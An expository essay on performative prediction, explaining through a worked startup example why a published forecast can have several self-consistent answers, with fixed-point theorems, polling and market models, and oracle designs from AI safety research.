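# Questions to an oracle whose answer changes the outcome, and why they can have several self-consistent answers

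## One question, three readings

An oracle is a predictor, human or machine, that only answers questions. Most questions people ask oracles are about events the answer cannot affect, such as the date of an eclipse. Other questions are about things people bring about, and people who have read a forecast may act differently because of it. The forecast is then one of the causes of the event it describes. Economists and sociologists have argued since the 1920s over whether public predictions of such events can be correct. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, formulated the problem mathematically in 1954. Machine learning researchers now call a prediction that influences its own target a performative prediction, and the problem has come up again in AI safety, where some researchers hope to build systems that only answer questions.

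A founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors and staff will see the answer too. If the number is high, more money arrives and people work harder; if it is low, some of the money stays away. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, uses this case to ask which number the oracle should report. Before anyone can settle that, the founder has to say what she meant, because her question has at least three readings:

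- The counterfactual reading: what would happen if nobody ever read the answer?
- The self-referential reading: what will happen once this answer has been read?
- The conditional reading: what would happen if you announced the value q? The oracle answers this for each q in turn.

### The same startup, different numbers

Heitzig supplies figures for the startup. With no answer from the oracle, its probability of success is 0.4. Call this the baseline. For every probability p that the oracle might announce, there is also a probability g(p) that the startup then has, once everybody has read p and done whatever they do about it. The rule g is the reaction function. It bundles together the founder's morale, the investors' caution and anything else that lies between the announcement and the outcome. If nobody reacts, g is flat and every announcement leaves the startup where it was. Heitzig's formula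 for g, rounded to two decimals, gives these values:

| The oracle announces | Probability of success afterwards |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.15 |
| 0.4 | 0.31 |
| 0.6 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.95 |

On the counterfactual reading, the correct answer is 0.4. But if the oracle gives that answer and everyone reads it, the probability drops to 0.31. Of a hundred founders in exactly this position who read "0.4", about 31 would succeed, so the answer is too high for them. Announcing 0.31 instead does not fix the error, because the lower number discourages people further and the probability falls to about 0.23.

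On the self-referential reading, the oracle must give a number that is still correct after it is announced. An announced value p meets this condition if g(p) = p, which makes it a self-consistent answer, or in mathematical terms a fixed point of g. In the table, 0.1 is self-consistent because one startup in ten succeeds when the oracle announces 0.1. In Heitzig's example, 0.8 and 0.9 are self-consistent too. So an oracle asked about the same company at the same time could truthfully answer 0.4 on one reading and 0.1 on another.

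On the conditional reading, the answer is the right-hand column of the table, extended to every value that could be announced. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, build their proposed AI system around queries of this sort. They train a predictor to estimate what would follow if the system released the value q, and they leave the choice of which value to release to separate software. They use these queries because each has one definite answer, which need not match the announced value. In the table, announcing 0.4 leads to 0.31.

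The conditional reading works best as a calculation that somebody carries out before deciding what to publish. Its full table contains the answers to the other two readings, since the baseline is in the top row and a search of the rest finds any values that reproduce themselves. But if the oracle gives the table to the founder, no row describes what she and her investors will do after reading it, because each row covers the announcement of a single number.

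Heitzig defines the baseline as the reaction when the oracle declines to answer, but investors who notice a refusal may worry. The case is slightly different if the oracle produces an answer that nobody opens, or if the founder never asks. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes one way to specify the case, in which people commit in advance to ignoring the predictor's output whenever a random number generator gives a certain result, and the predictor describes what happens on those occasions. For the startup, we assume the baseline is 0.4 in all these cases.

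The gap between the readings depends on how strongly people react to the prediction. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes an extreme case, in which a machine predicts what people will do next with 99% accuracy, including Bob, as long as he hasn't seen the prediction. If Bob is shown a probability p of at least 0.5 that he will do something, he refuses to do it, so g(p) is 0. If p is lower, he does it, so g(p) is 1. No announced probability is therefore correct. The machine is nearly perfect on the counterfactual reading, even though the self-referential reading has no correct answer.

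The same gap appears in an experiment in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), where an oracle learned to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies whose investors and customers respond to its predictions. The experimenters measured its error separately for rounds when nobody could see the prediction and rounds when the public knew it. The oracle trained only on the unseen rounds, so it was learning the counterfactual reading. That reading appeals to people who worry that a predictor might otherwise gain from steering events.

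### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 and illustrated it with a run on a bank. A rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail. Depositors hurry to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because it does not hold all its deposits in cash. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) recounts that Merton invented the bank as a parable. His definition requires a belief that is false at the start and prompts the behaviour that makes it true. An announcement of 0.1 to the founder fits this definition closely. The startup's chance would have been 0.4 if the oracle had kept quiet, so 0.1 would have been wrong.

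A traffic forecast can be an everyday example of the opposite kind, a self-defeating prediction, which becomes false because of how people respond to it. For example, a radio station warns of heavy congestion on the ring road, enough drivers take another route, and traffic on the ring road flows freely.

Later writers have loosened both terms. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, call a forecast self-fulfilling if it causes itself to be correct, even if it was not false to begin with. They call it self-defeating if it causes itself to be incorrect, which they formalise as any mismatch between the forecast and the distribution that results from making it. In the startup notation, this means any p for which g(p) ≠ p.

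The formal definition of a self-defeating prediction covers more cases than the ordinary phrase does. If the oracle announces 0.6, the startup's chance rises from 0.4 to 0.54, and most people would say the optimism had partly fulfilled itself. But 0.54 is still below 0.6, so under the formal definition the prediction defeats itself. Both descriptions are correct, because the first compares the outcome with the baseline and the second compares it with the announced value. Loose discussions of self-fulfilling forecasts often switch between the two comparisons.

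### What the founder has not said

She asks "how likely is my startup to succeed?" without specifying which reading she means or what counts as success. Still trading in three years, turning a profit and selling the company for more than the investors put in are different events with different probabilities, and the announcement affects them to different degrees. If success means closing the next funding round, it depends almost entirely on how investors respond to the number, so g will be steep. If success means that a laboratory test of the product comes out well, the announcement may hardly matter.

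She also hasn't said who will read the answer. If only she sees it, it can change how hard she works and whether she gives up. If the investors see it, it can change her bank balance. If her staff see it, they may start answering recruiters' calls. Each audience has its own reaction function, so "the probability of success after the answer is known" is undefined until someone specifies the audience.

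The answer's effect also depends on when it arrives and whether readers believe it. An answer that arrives the week before a funding round can influence investments that it would be too late to affect a week later. Investors who have seen the oracle get forty companies right will respond differently from investors who think it's a gimmick.

More careful wording closes most of these gaps. The founder could ask for the probability that her company has positive operating profit in its accounts for 2029, given that the oracle sends its answer to her and to four named investors on 1 March and to nobody else. She can check that the event is clearly defined by considering whether someone with all the records of the future could say yes or no without asking her anything, and her improved question passes this check.

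Belief is harder, because she cannot stipulate it. If she writes "assume that everybody trusts the answer", she is asking about investors she may not have. The oracle must also estimate whether her actual investors trust it, and if that estimate is poor, its estimate of g will be poor too.

Careful wording specifies one event, one audience and one date, and so fixes the reaction function, giving one curve g and one baseline. She could still want to know the height of the baseline, a point where the announced value reproduces itself, or the whole curve. These are separate pieces of information, and all three remain well defined once the wording is precise. She can select a reading by adding a phrase such as "assuming nobody reads this" or "now that we have all read this", but each phrase produces a different question, and being precise about profits and dates doesn't tell her which one to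 ask.

She might also try to avoid the problem by asking how likely success is if she raises the money and how likely it is if she doesn't. Boeken and colleagues call the answer a conditional forecast, and cite projections of global temperature under different pollution scenarios as an example. This differs from the conditional reading, which supposes an announcement rather than an action. If the announcement affects the outcome only through that action, and nothing else influences both the action and the outcome, the forecast for each action stays correct whatever the oracle announces. The first condition is demanding for a startup, because the announced number would have to affect success only through the funding decision, and not through morale, hiring or customers.

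### An announcement as evidence and as an intervention

Another ambiguity is that people often write the reaction function as a conditional probability, P(success | the oracle announces p), which can mean two things.

Suppose the oracle has seen the startup's order book and the investors have not. The oracle tends to announce high numbers when the order book is full. Someone who learns only that the oracle announced 0.9 can infer that the order book is probably full, and should expect success partly for that reason. In this case, the announcement is evidence about what the oracle knows. Now suppose a clerk sets the number to 0.9 without looking at anything. People may still react to the announcement, but it gives no information about the order book. In this case, the announcement is an intervention. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, the probability of success in this second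 case is P(success | do(the oracle announces 0.9)), where "do" marks the intervention.

The two can differ widely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* entry gives the example of Cheryl, whose occasional potassium deficiency makes her likely to eat bananas and to get migraines. The bananas don't cause the migraines. On days when she happens to eat one, her probability of a migraine is about 0.65, because eating a banana is a sign of the deficiency. If she eats one because someone else chose her breakfast, the probability is 0.26, the same as on a random day.

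The reaction function g must treat the announcement as an intervention. To compute g(0.9), the oracle has to work out what announcing 0.9 would cause, holding fixed everything that is already true of the startup. If it treated its hypothetical answer as evidence, it would reason that it announces 0.9 only when the order book is full, conclude that the order book is full, and find its answer confirmed. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of this mistake. A model learns from records of an expert who knows which of two boxes holds a prize and always opens that one. The model does not know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. It then treats its choice as evidence and predicts a prize with certainty, because the opened box in the records always held the prize. The correct probability is one half, which the model would get by treating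 its choice as an intervention.

Bengio and colleagues build the rule into their design, so that supposing the system has released the value q may change its estimates of the future but not of the past. Their condition for a self-consistent answer is therefore q = Q(y | x, do(answer = q)), where Q is the predictor's estimate, y is the event and x is whatever the asker has specified. This is the same condition as g(p) = p, but with the intervention made explicit.

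Unlike the oracle, the investors are right to treat the announcement as evidence. If they thought a clerk had made it up, they would ignore it and g would be flat. Heitzig adds that the distinction between conditioning and intervening matters for the oracle's own calculation only if the oracle models the process that generates its reports. If somebody outside gives it a hypothetical report and asks what would follow, both give the same number.

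## The view that a correct public prediction exists and that this is enough

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics could not forecast the economy, because any forecast published with enough authority would change what people do and so change the outcome it was about (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*). He thought this problem separated social events in general from natural ones.

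He illustrated it with a story by Arthur Conan Doyle. Sherlock Holmes takes the train from London to Dover with Professor Moriarty after him, and the train stops once on the way. Holmes expects Moriarty to hire a faster train and wait at Dover, so he gets off at the intermediate station and escapes. But if Moriarty had foreseen this, he would have gone to the intermediate station, and if Holmes had foreseen that, he would have stayed on the train. Similarly, a forecaster can correct her published forecast for people's reaction to it, but they then react to the corrected forecast, and she has to start again.

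The philosopher Karl Popper called a prediction's influence on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", after the legend in which Oedipus's parents abandon him because of a prophecy and so bring it about. Popper used the name for predictions that prevent an event as well as those that cause it. If a trusted forecaster says that share prices will rise for three days and then fall, traders will sell on the third day and prices will fall early.

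### The argument of 1954

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, replied that reactions do not make a correct forecast impossible. They distinguished private predictions, which the people concerned never learn about, from public predictions, which can alter the course of events. They then asked under what conditions a public prediction still comes true. (A private prediction can have effects too, if the forecaster acts on it. An investor who privately expects the startup to fail may sell her stake, and other investors may react to the sale.)

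In their model of an ordinary commodity market, producers decide how much to supply based on the price they expect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that farmers who expect a price P bring P/2 + 10 tonnes to market, and that buyers pay 100 − Q when there are Q tonnes for sale. The price is then R(P) = 90 − P/2. If there is no forecast, the farmers expect last year's price of 40, bring 30 tonnes and receive 70. A forecaster who privately predicts 70 is right. If she publishes 70 and the farmers believe her, they bring 45 tonnes and the price is 55. If she publishes 60 instead, they bring 40 tonnes and the price is 60.

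She can find the number 60 before publishing anything by solving P = 90 − P/2. For probabilities, an equation of this kind always has a solution if the reaction function g is continuous, meaning roughly that its graph has no jumps. To prove this, let d(p) = g(p) − p, the amount by which the outcome exceeds the announcement.

1. At p = 0, d(0) = g(0), which cannot be negative.
2. At p = 1, d(1) = g(1) − 1, which cannot be positive.
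3. If d is zero at either end, that end is a self-consistent answer.
4. Otherwise d is positive at 0 and negative at 1. Since d is continuous, the intermediate value theorem says that it equals zero somewhere in between, and there g(p) = p.

For the founder's startup, d(0) is 0.05 and d(1) is −0.05, so d must cross zero somewhere in between. Herbert Simon published a version of the argument in the same year and presented it as a drawing, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner reproduce. It shows a square with the announcement along the bottom, the outcome up the side, and a diagonal where the two are equal. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge that stays inside the square must touch the diagonal.

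The proof shows that there is at least one crossing but doesn't limit how many there are. Heitzig's startup example has three, and guaranteeing only one requires further assumptions about how steep g is.

Continuity alone does not guarantee that a correct public prediction exists. Probabilities always stay between 0 and 1, but prices need not stay within any limits. If sellers always charged one euro more than the announced price, the reaction would be continuous and every announcement would be wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani therefore assumed that the reaction was bounded as well as continuous.

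### Several forecasts at once

Suppose the founder asks how likely the company is to close its next funding round, keep its chief engineer and turn a profit. Investors may hold back their money if they read that the engineer will probably leave, and the engineer may leave after reading that the funding is doubtful. The oracle must work out the three probabilities together, because the correct value of each depends on what it announces about the others.

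The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer had proved the theorem for this case around 1910. Let K be a non-empty set in n-dimensional space that is closed (it includes its boundary), bounded and convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points). If G is a continuous function from K to K, then G(x) = x for at least one point x in K. The founder's possible triples of probabilities form a cube, which meets these conditions, so at least one triple is self-consistent if the reactions are continuous. The intermediate value argument is the case n = 1.

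Convexity rules out sets with holes. Rotating a flat ring by a quarter turn is continuous and leaves the ring occupying the same space, but every point on it moves. On a full disc, the centre would not move.

### Polls that change elections

Simon was interested in election polls. Some voters back the likely winner (the bandwagon effect), and others back the candidate who is behind (the underdog effect). Suppose that 55% of voters would choose candidate A if nobody published a poll, and that A gains 0.2 points for every point by which the published figure exceeds 50%. If a pollster publishes 55%, A will receive 56%. If she publishes 56.25%, A will receive exactly that. If underdog voters outweigh bandwagon voters and A instead loses 0.2 points for every such point, the correct figure is about 54.2%.

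When the underdog effect is strong, the figure a pollster publishes can decide who wins. Suppose A would get 55% if no poll were published, and that each published point above 50 lowers A's share by 1.5 points, while each point below 50 raises it by the same amount. If the pollster publishes 55, A gets 47.5% and loses. If she publishes 52, A gets 52% and wins.

The same election shows that repeatedly correcting a forecast to match the voters' response can fail to reach a correct forecast even when one exists. If the pollster corrects 55 to 47.5 and publishes that, A gets 58.75. If she then publishes 58.75, A gets about 41.9. Each correction takes her further from 52, which would have been correct if she had published it.

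The philosopher Roger Buck took the theorem to be about such corrections. On his account, a correct public prediction is possible if the adjusted forecasts converge, because the forecaster eventually catches up. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that this was an "admittedly tempting mistake". In the farmers' market the forecasts do converge, going 70, 55, 62.5, 58.75 and so on towards 60. In the election they don't, yet the theorem holds in both cases.

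### What the forecaster has to know

Grunberg and Modigliani concluded from their theorem that the main difficulties of predicting social events are the difficulties of private prediction. On this view, if a forecaster understands a market well enough to predict it privately, publishing the prediction adds no obstacle in principle. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), the economist John Muth built on the 1954 proofs in his 1961 work on rational expectations, the theory that people's expectations agree with the predictions of an economist's model. Modigliani and Simon were both critical of that theory.

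But a public forecast requires more knowledge than a private one. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster must know how much people will believe her, since their reaction depends on it. Suppose the farmers in the market example give equal weight to her forecast, P, and last year's price of 40. The price is then 80 − P/4, so the correct public forecast is 64. If she assumes they believe her fully and publishes 60, the price will be 65. Each degree of belief has its own correct forecast, so a correct forecast can exist without the forecaster ever learning what it is.

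Palacio-Vera's own model divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers choosing between two roads are hermits, because they want the empty road, while depositors during a bank run are trackers. In a population of only trackers, any forecast comes true if everyone believes it. If people believe it only in part, it fails. For example, a forecaster who knows that the real figure will be half of what she announces might announce that 7/8 of a group will cooperate, but correctly expect 7/16 in private.

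When the group contains enough hermits, expectations matter less in the long run. People who guess wrong revise their expectations, and as long as they correct only part of each error, behaviour settles at a level that does not depend on the forecast. A forecaster who names that level is eventually right even if few people believed her at first. This helps with traffic that repeats every morning, but it helps the founder much less, because she has one company and her investors can't revise their expectations hundreds of times before it succeeds or fails.

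### Whether reactions are continuous

Most published criticisms of the theorem concern continuity. The Norwegian mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected in the early 1980s that Simon was wrong to use continuous variables for an election, since people cast whole votes. He also doubted that mathematics alone could establish what is possible in society. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* similarly argues that Simon's proof depends on assumptions about society and hardly at all on mathematics.

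The cosmologist John Barrow repeated the complaint about continuity in a 1998 letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, writing that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". He was answering the economist Steven Durlauf, who had reviewed his book *Impossibility* and thought the objection completely missed the point about self-consistent prediction.

Barrow is right that the theorem does not literally apply to whole votes, but a nearly correct forecast still exists if voters react gradually. Suppose that a million people vote and the pollster has to announce a whole number of votes, k, for a candidate. Let R(k) be the number that the candidate then receives. R(k) is at least k when k is 0 and at most k when k is a million, so there are two neighbouring numbers, k and k + 1, where R(k) is at least k and R(k + 1) is at most k + 1. If adding one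 vote to the announcement never changes the result by more than 999 votes, at least one of these two forecasts is wrong by no more than 500 votes, or 0.05% of the electorate, which any pollster would accept.

Aubert's second objection is harder to assess because the theorem is conditional. If voters react continuously, a correct forecast exists, but someone still has to find out whether they do.

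In the founder's case the oracle announces a probability, which can vary smoothly even when each investor's decision is yes or no. An investor who funds the company whenever the announced figure exceeds some cut-off switches abruptly from no to yes at that point. But if the oracle knows only that her cut-off lies between 0.45 and 0.55, and considers every value there equally likely, the probability that she invests rises steadily as the announced figure moves through that range, so uncertainty about individual investors smooths g.

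This doesn't work if the cut-off is common knowledge. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives the example of school counsellors who give extra attention to pupils whose predicted chance of doing well is below a fixed threshold. A tiny change in a prediction near the threshold then makes a large difference to what a pupil receives. Some critics think such cases are typical. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* cites Henshel's *The Grunberg/Modigliani and Simon possibility theorem* (1995) for the view that continuous reactions contradict what we know about social life, so the theorem rarely applies. That seems too strong for the founder's question, where a dozen people with private and uncertain cut-offs influence the result, but it would be a fair objection if a single bank decided by a published formula.

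Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modeled a whole exchange economy under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data.

In an example David Kreps published in 1977, no rule for inferring drought from the price of grain stays correct once traders use it. If traders can tell from the price whether a drought is coming, their trading moves the price to the same level in drought years and normal years, and the price no longer contains any information about drought. If they can't tell, the price differs between the two kinds of year, and anyone could learn to infer drought from it. The founder avoids this problem as long as she asks for one number based on facts that are already fixed. She might not avoid it if the oracle updated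 its forecast from the startup's share price.

### An asker who does the opposite

A self-consistent answer can still exist when g has jumps. If investors rush to invest as soon as the announcement reaches 0.5, g jumps upward, and at least one self-consistent answer survives as long as all the jumps are upward. Only a downward jump from above the diagonal to below it can leave no self-consistent answer.

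Bob, in the earlier example, produces such a jump by refusing to do whatever the machine predicts he will probably do. An institution can produce one without trying to defy the prediction. Suppose a regional development fund supports only companies that look likely to fail, and pays out if the oracle announces a success probability below 0.5. A startup succeeds with probability 0.7 if it gets the money and 0.3 if it doesn't. Any announcement below 0.5 therefore makes the actual probability 0.7, and any other announcement makes it 0.3, so no announcement is correct.

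The oracle can restore agreement on average between its predictions and the outcomes by choosing its answers at random. Suppose it gives 0.49 to about 49% of startups in this position and 0.50 to the rest. The average prediction is 0.495. The startups given 0.49 get the money and the others do not, so the average rate of success is also 0.495.

This is weaker than what the founder wanted. Of the startups that heard 0.49, 70% succeed, and of those that heard 0.50, only 30% do. The forecasts are right on average but wrong for every company, and anyone who tracks the two groups separately will notice.

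*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses randomness for a similar purpose. It introduces a mathematical object called a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. Each question is whether a given program outputs 1 with a probability above a given threshold. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above the threshold and no if it is below. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

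A program can ask the oracle whether the program will output 1 with probability above one half, and then do the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answers yes, the program outputs 0, and if it always answers no, the program outputs 1, so both answers are wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and the oracle is allowed to answer at random in that case. The oracle can therefore answer consistently even when a program does the opposite of its answer. Fallenstein and colleagues use this to describe rational players in a game as ordinary parts of one another's environment, with no special status in the theory.

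If the program instead outputs 1 when the answer is yes and 0 when the answer is no, an oracle is right about it whether it always says yes, always says no, or tosses a fair coin. More than one reflective oracle can therefore exist. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) also supports this conclusion, because it shows that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a computer can approach their answers through revised guesses that eventually settle, and others are not. The paper uses reflective oracles to show how players can learn to predict one another, but acknowledges that its critical assumption, that all players consult the same oracle, is hard to justify. Two players with different oracles might each hold expectations that are self-consistent but incompatible with the other's.

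### Learning a correct forecast from experience

The 1954 proofs show that a correct forecast exists, but they do not give a practical way to find it when nobody knows the reaction function. Perdomo supplies a method that works by trial and error over many cases and does not require continuity in how people react.

In his setting, a forecaster sees some features x of each case, such as a startup's sales and the size of its team. She announces a probability p, and then observes an outcome y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The outcome may depend on x and p in any way whatever, but the announcement does not change the features. Perdomo asks that the forecasts pass a collection of tests, each of them a function c(x, p) that gives more weight to some cases than to others. The forecasts pass, to within an error ε, if

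|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε

for every test c in the collection, where E is the average over cases. If the only test is c = 1, the condition says that the average forecast equals the average outcome. A test that equals 1 for software companies and 0 for all others checks the same thing among software companies. The more tests there are, the closer the forecasts must come to the true probability for each type of case. The name for this property is multicalibration.

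Perdomo borrows his algorithms from online forecasting, where researchers have long studied a harder problem in which an opponent sees each forecast and then chooses the outcome to make it wrong. Whatever the opponent does, certain algorithms keep the total error on every test growing more slowly than the number of rounds. This guarantee also holds when investors react to a forecast, because they cannot be worse than an opponent who tries to falsify it.

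One of them, called K29, considers each possible forecast p for the new case and adds up its errors in past cases, giving more weight to those that resemble the new case and had forecasts close to p. A positive total means that outcomes in such cases tended to exceed the forecasts. If the total is positive or zero at p = 1, K29 announces 1, and if it is negative or zero at p = 0, K29 announces 0. Otherwise it searches for a value of p at which the total is zero. Such a value exists by the intermediate value theorem, because the weights vary continuously with p. The theorem of 1954 also relied on continuity, but it needed the audience's reaction to be continuous, which the forecaster cannot control, whereas she chooses the weights in K29 and can make them continuous.

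After n rounds, the algorithm has used n forecasting rules, one per round. For each new case, Perdomo's final predictor picks one of these rules at random and announces its forecast. This random choice provides the randomness that the development fund example needed. He proves that, with high probability, the predictor's error on every test shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, which is the best possible rate even when nobody reacts to forecasts.

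His bound for K29 shrinks slowly. With ten tests and 95% confidence, it allows an error of about 0.12 after 10,000 rounds and about 0.012 after a million. Real performance may be much better than these worst-case figures, but few people will have data on a million startups. The final predictor also depends on the reaction rule staying the same throughout, but investors who watch an oracle improve over several years will probably come to trust it more and react differently. The founder has only one company, and the guarantee would be that the oracle's forecasts are right on average across many companies like hers, under the tests that somebody chose.

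### Accurate forecasts that are of little use

Perdomo does not think passing such tests is enough. He shows that a multicalibrated forecaster is also "performatively stable", meaning that no predictor in a chosen set would have had a lower squared error on the data her own forecasts produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this kind of stability to an echo chamber, because the forecaster only sees outcomes that her forecasts influenced. A different forecast might have led to outcomes that were far easier to predict.

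His example has no features and a simple reaction function. If the announced p is 0.5 or less, the true probability is p + 0.01, and if p is above 0.5, it is p − 0.01. The function jumps downward at 0.5, so no single number is self-consistent, and every possible announcement misses by exactly one percentage point. Now let the forecaster toss a fair coin between 0.5 and a number very slightly higher. One announcement is too low by 0.01 and the other is too high by 0.01, so the average forecast equals the average outcome. Any test that varies continuously with p treats the two announcements as nearly the same, and the errors cancel there as well. (A test that switched on just above 0.5 would catch the error. Perdomo's introduction mentions all bounded tests, but his proof covers only the continuous ones.)

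These forecasts are almost perfectly calibrated but nearly useless. The event happens about half the time and the forecast is always about one half, so the forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes. Their average squared error is about 0.25. If the forecaster announced 0 instead, the event would happen 1% of the time and her squared error would be 0.01. If she announced 1, it would happen 99% of the time and her error would be the same. In Perdomo's example, the calibrated forecaster has the worst squared error available, and she would do best by pushing the outcome to either extreme.

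He concludes that a good forecaster has to steer events as well as describe them. His example refutes the idea that calibration is enough to make a public forecast good. A founder, for instance, might not want an oracle that improves its record by making her failure certain. Whether self-consistency would serve her any better is a separate question.

The founder's own reaction function has no jump, so she doesn't need a coin toss. If thousands of startups had exactly her prospects and investors, an oracle that told all of them 0.1 would pass every one of Perdomo's tests, because 10% of them would succeed. It would also pass if it told them all 0.9, because 90% would then succeed.

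## Why there can be several self-consistent answers

Heitzig's formula for the founder's reaction function is

g(p) = p + (p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(αp + β), with α = −25/12 and β = −25/36.

Everything after the first p is the amount by which the outcome exceeds the announcement. This amount is a product of four factors, so it is zero whenever one of them is. The first three factors are zero at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, so each of those numbers comes true if the oracle announces it. The fourth is zero only at p = −1/3, which is not a probability, so there are no other self-consistent answers. The curve rises throughout, from 0.05 to 0.95, so a more hopeful announcement always helps this company.

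### Where repeated asking leads

Suppose the founder repeatedly asks the oracle and lets everyone react to its answer. After the first answer, the oracle always replies with the probability that its previous answer produced. The table shows the successive answers for four starting values.

| First announcement | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | After 10 | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
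| 0.40 | 0.308 | 0.227 | 0.170 | 0.101 | 0.1 |
| 0.79 | 0.788 | 0.786 | 0.784 | 0.741 | 0.1 |
| 0.81 | 0.812 | 0.813 | 0.815 | 0.837 | 0.9 |
| 1.00 | 0.950 | 0.933 | 0.923 | 0.904 | 0.9 |

The starting value determines where the process ends. The answers 0.1 and 0.9 are stable, because re-asking from a nearby value leads back to them. The answer 0.8 is unstable, because the process stays there only if it starts exactly there. The basin of 0.1, the set of starting values that end at 0.1, contains everything below 0.8, and the basin of 0.9 contains everything above. No step can jump from one basin to the other, because g is increasing. For example, if p is below 0.8, then g(p) is below g(0.8), which is 0.8.

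The baseline of 0.4 is therefore in the pessimistic basin. So is 0.75, although it is much closer to 0.9 than to 0.1.

An oracle can run this process as a calculation before it announces anything. If the founder actually published ten forecasts in a row, the table would hold only for investors who responded to the latest number and ignored the earlier ones. Investors who had watched the forecast fall from 0.40 to 0.17 might well react to the fall itself.

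### How steep the reaction has to be

The slope of g is how many percentage points the outcome moves when the announcement moves by one point. At a self-consistent answer, it equals 1 plus the product of the three nonzero factors. At 0.1 this gives 1 + (−0.7)(−0.8)(−0.903), or about 0.49, so each round of re-asking roughly halves the distance to 0.1. At 0.9 the slope is about 0.79, so the distance to 0.9 shrinks by about a fifth each round. At 0.8 it is about 1.17, so the distance to 0.8 grows by about a sixth.

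The instability of 0.8 matters only if somebody asks again, and doesn't make it a less correct answer. An answer that narrowly misses 0.8 is even more accurate than one that misses a stable answer by the same amount. Announcing 0.79 leads to 0.788, an error of 0.002, while announcing 0.11 leads to 0.105, an error of 0.005.

The slope also determines whether there can be several answers at all. Suppose that p and q are both self-consistent and q is the larger. Raising the announcement from p to q then raises the outcome from p to q as well, so the average slope between them is

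(g(q) − g(p)) / (q − p) = (q − p) / (q − p) = 1.

The slope must average 1 between any two self-consistent answers, so there cannot be two if the slope is below 1 everywhere. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove uniqueness using Banach's fixed-point theorem. The theorem applies if, for some number L below 1, the outcome never moves by more than L times the change in the announcement. There is then exactly one self-consistent answer, and re-asking approaches it from any starting value.

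Banach's condition rules out steep falls as well as steep rises. In the election with the strong underdog effect, the slope was −1.5. Because this is below 1, 52% was the only correct forecast. But each change in the forecast moved the result 1.5 times as far in the opposite direction, so repeated correction led away from 52%.

There can therefore be several self-consistent answers only if the outcome reacts strongly to the answer somewhere. The slope of the founder's curve averages 1 between p = 0.1 and p = 0.8 but starts at 0.49, so it must exceed 1 further along. It is above 1 from about p = 0.41 to p = 0.85 and peaks at about 1.33 near p = 0.66.

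The same calculation limits how far apart the answers can be. If the oracle's choice of announcement can shift the startup's chances by at most ten percentage points, no two self-consistent answers can differ by more than ten points. For 0.1 and 0.9 both to be self-consistent, the announcement alone must be able to shift the chances by eighty points. That is a large effect for a forecast, and for many questions the announcement will not have it.

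A steep stretch of the curve is necessary for several answers but not sufficient. Suppose one of the founder's investors is slightly more cautious, which lowers the whole curve by half a percentage point. All the slopes stay the same, but 0.8 and 0.9 disappear and the only self-consistent answer is about 0.09. The two high answers existed only because the outcome exceeded the announcement between them, by at most 0.46 points. An oracle would need results from more than 20,000 identical startups to confirm so small a gap. The low answer is much more robust. To remove it, the curve would have to rise by more than nine points for announcements around 0.4.

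### Why stable and unstable answers alternate

Suppose a reaction curve starts above the diagonal and ends below it, as the founder's does, and crosses the diagonal with a slope other than 1 wherever they meet. The first crossing takes the curve from above the diagonal to below it, so its slope there is less than 1. Any second crossing must bring it back above, which requires a slope greater than 1, and the one after that takes it below again. Since the curve ends below the diagonal, the number of crossings is odd.

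If the curve never falls, a crossing is stable where the curve's slope is below 1 and unstable where it is above 1. The self-consistent answers therefore alternate between stable and unstable, starting and ending with a stable one. A crossing where the curve falls steeply may also be unstable, as in the election.

A curve can also touch the diagonal without crossing it. If the founder's curve drops by just under half a point, the answers 0.8 and 0.9 merge into one near 0.85. Re-asking from slightly above this answer leads to it, but starting slightly below leads down to about 0.09.

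### When every answer is self-consistent

In the limiting case g(p) = p, the slope is 1 everywhere and any announcement comes true. Bouchaud and Farmer built an economic model on this assumption in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi-Non-Ergodicity & Wealth Inequality* (2020). A large population repeatedly tries to predict a yes-or-no event, and the event's true probability is the average of their beliefs. The event might be an influential journalist writing an optimistic article, which is more likely when the public is optimistic. If everyone believes the probability is 0.3, then it is 0.3, and the same holds for any other value.

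People in Bouchaud and Farmer's model learn by averaging the outcomes they have seen, not by consulting an oracle. In simulations of 500,000 people with random initial beliefs, almost all disagreement vanished within 75 rounds, but each of three runs settled on a different probability.

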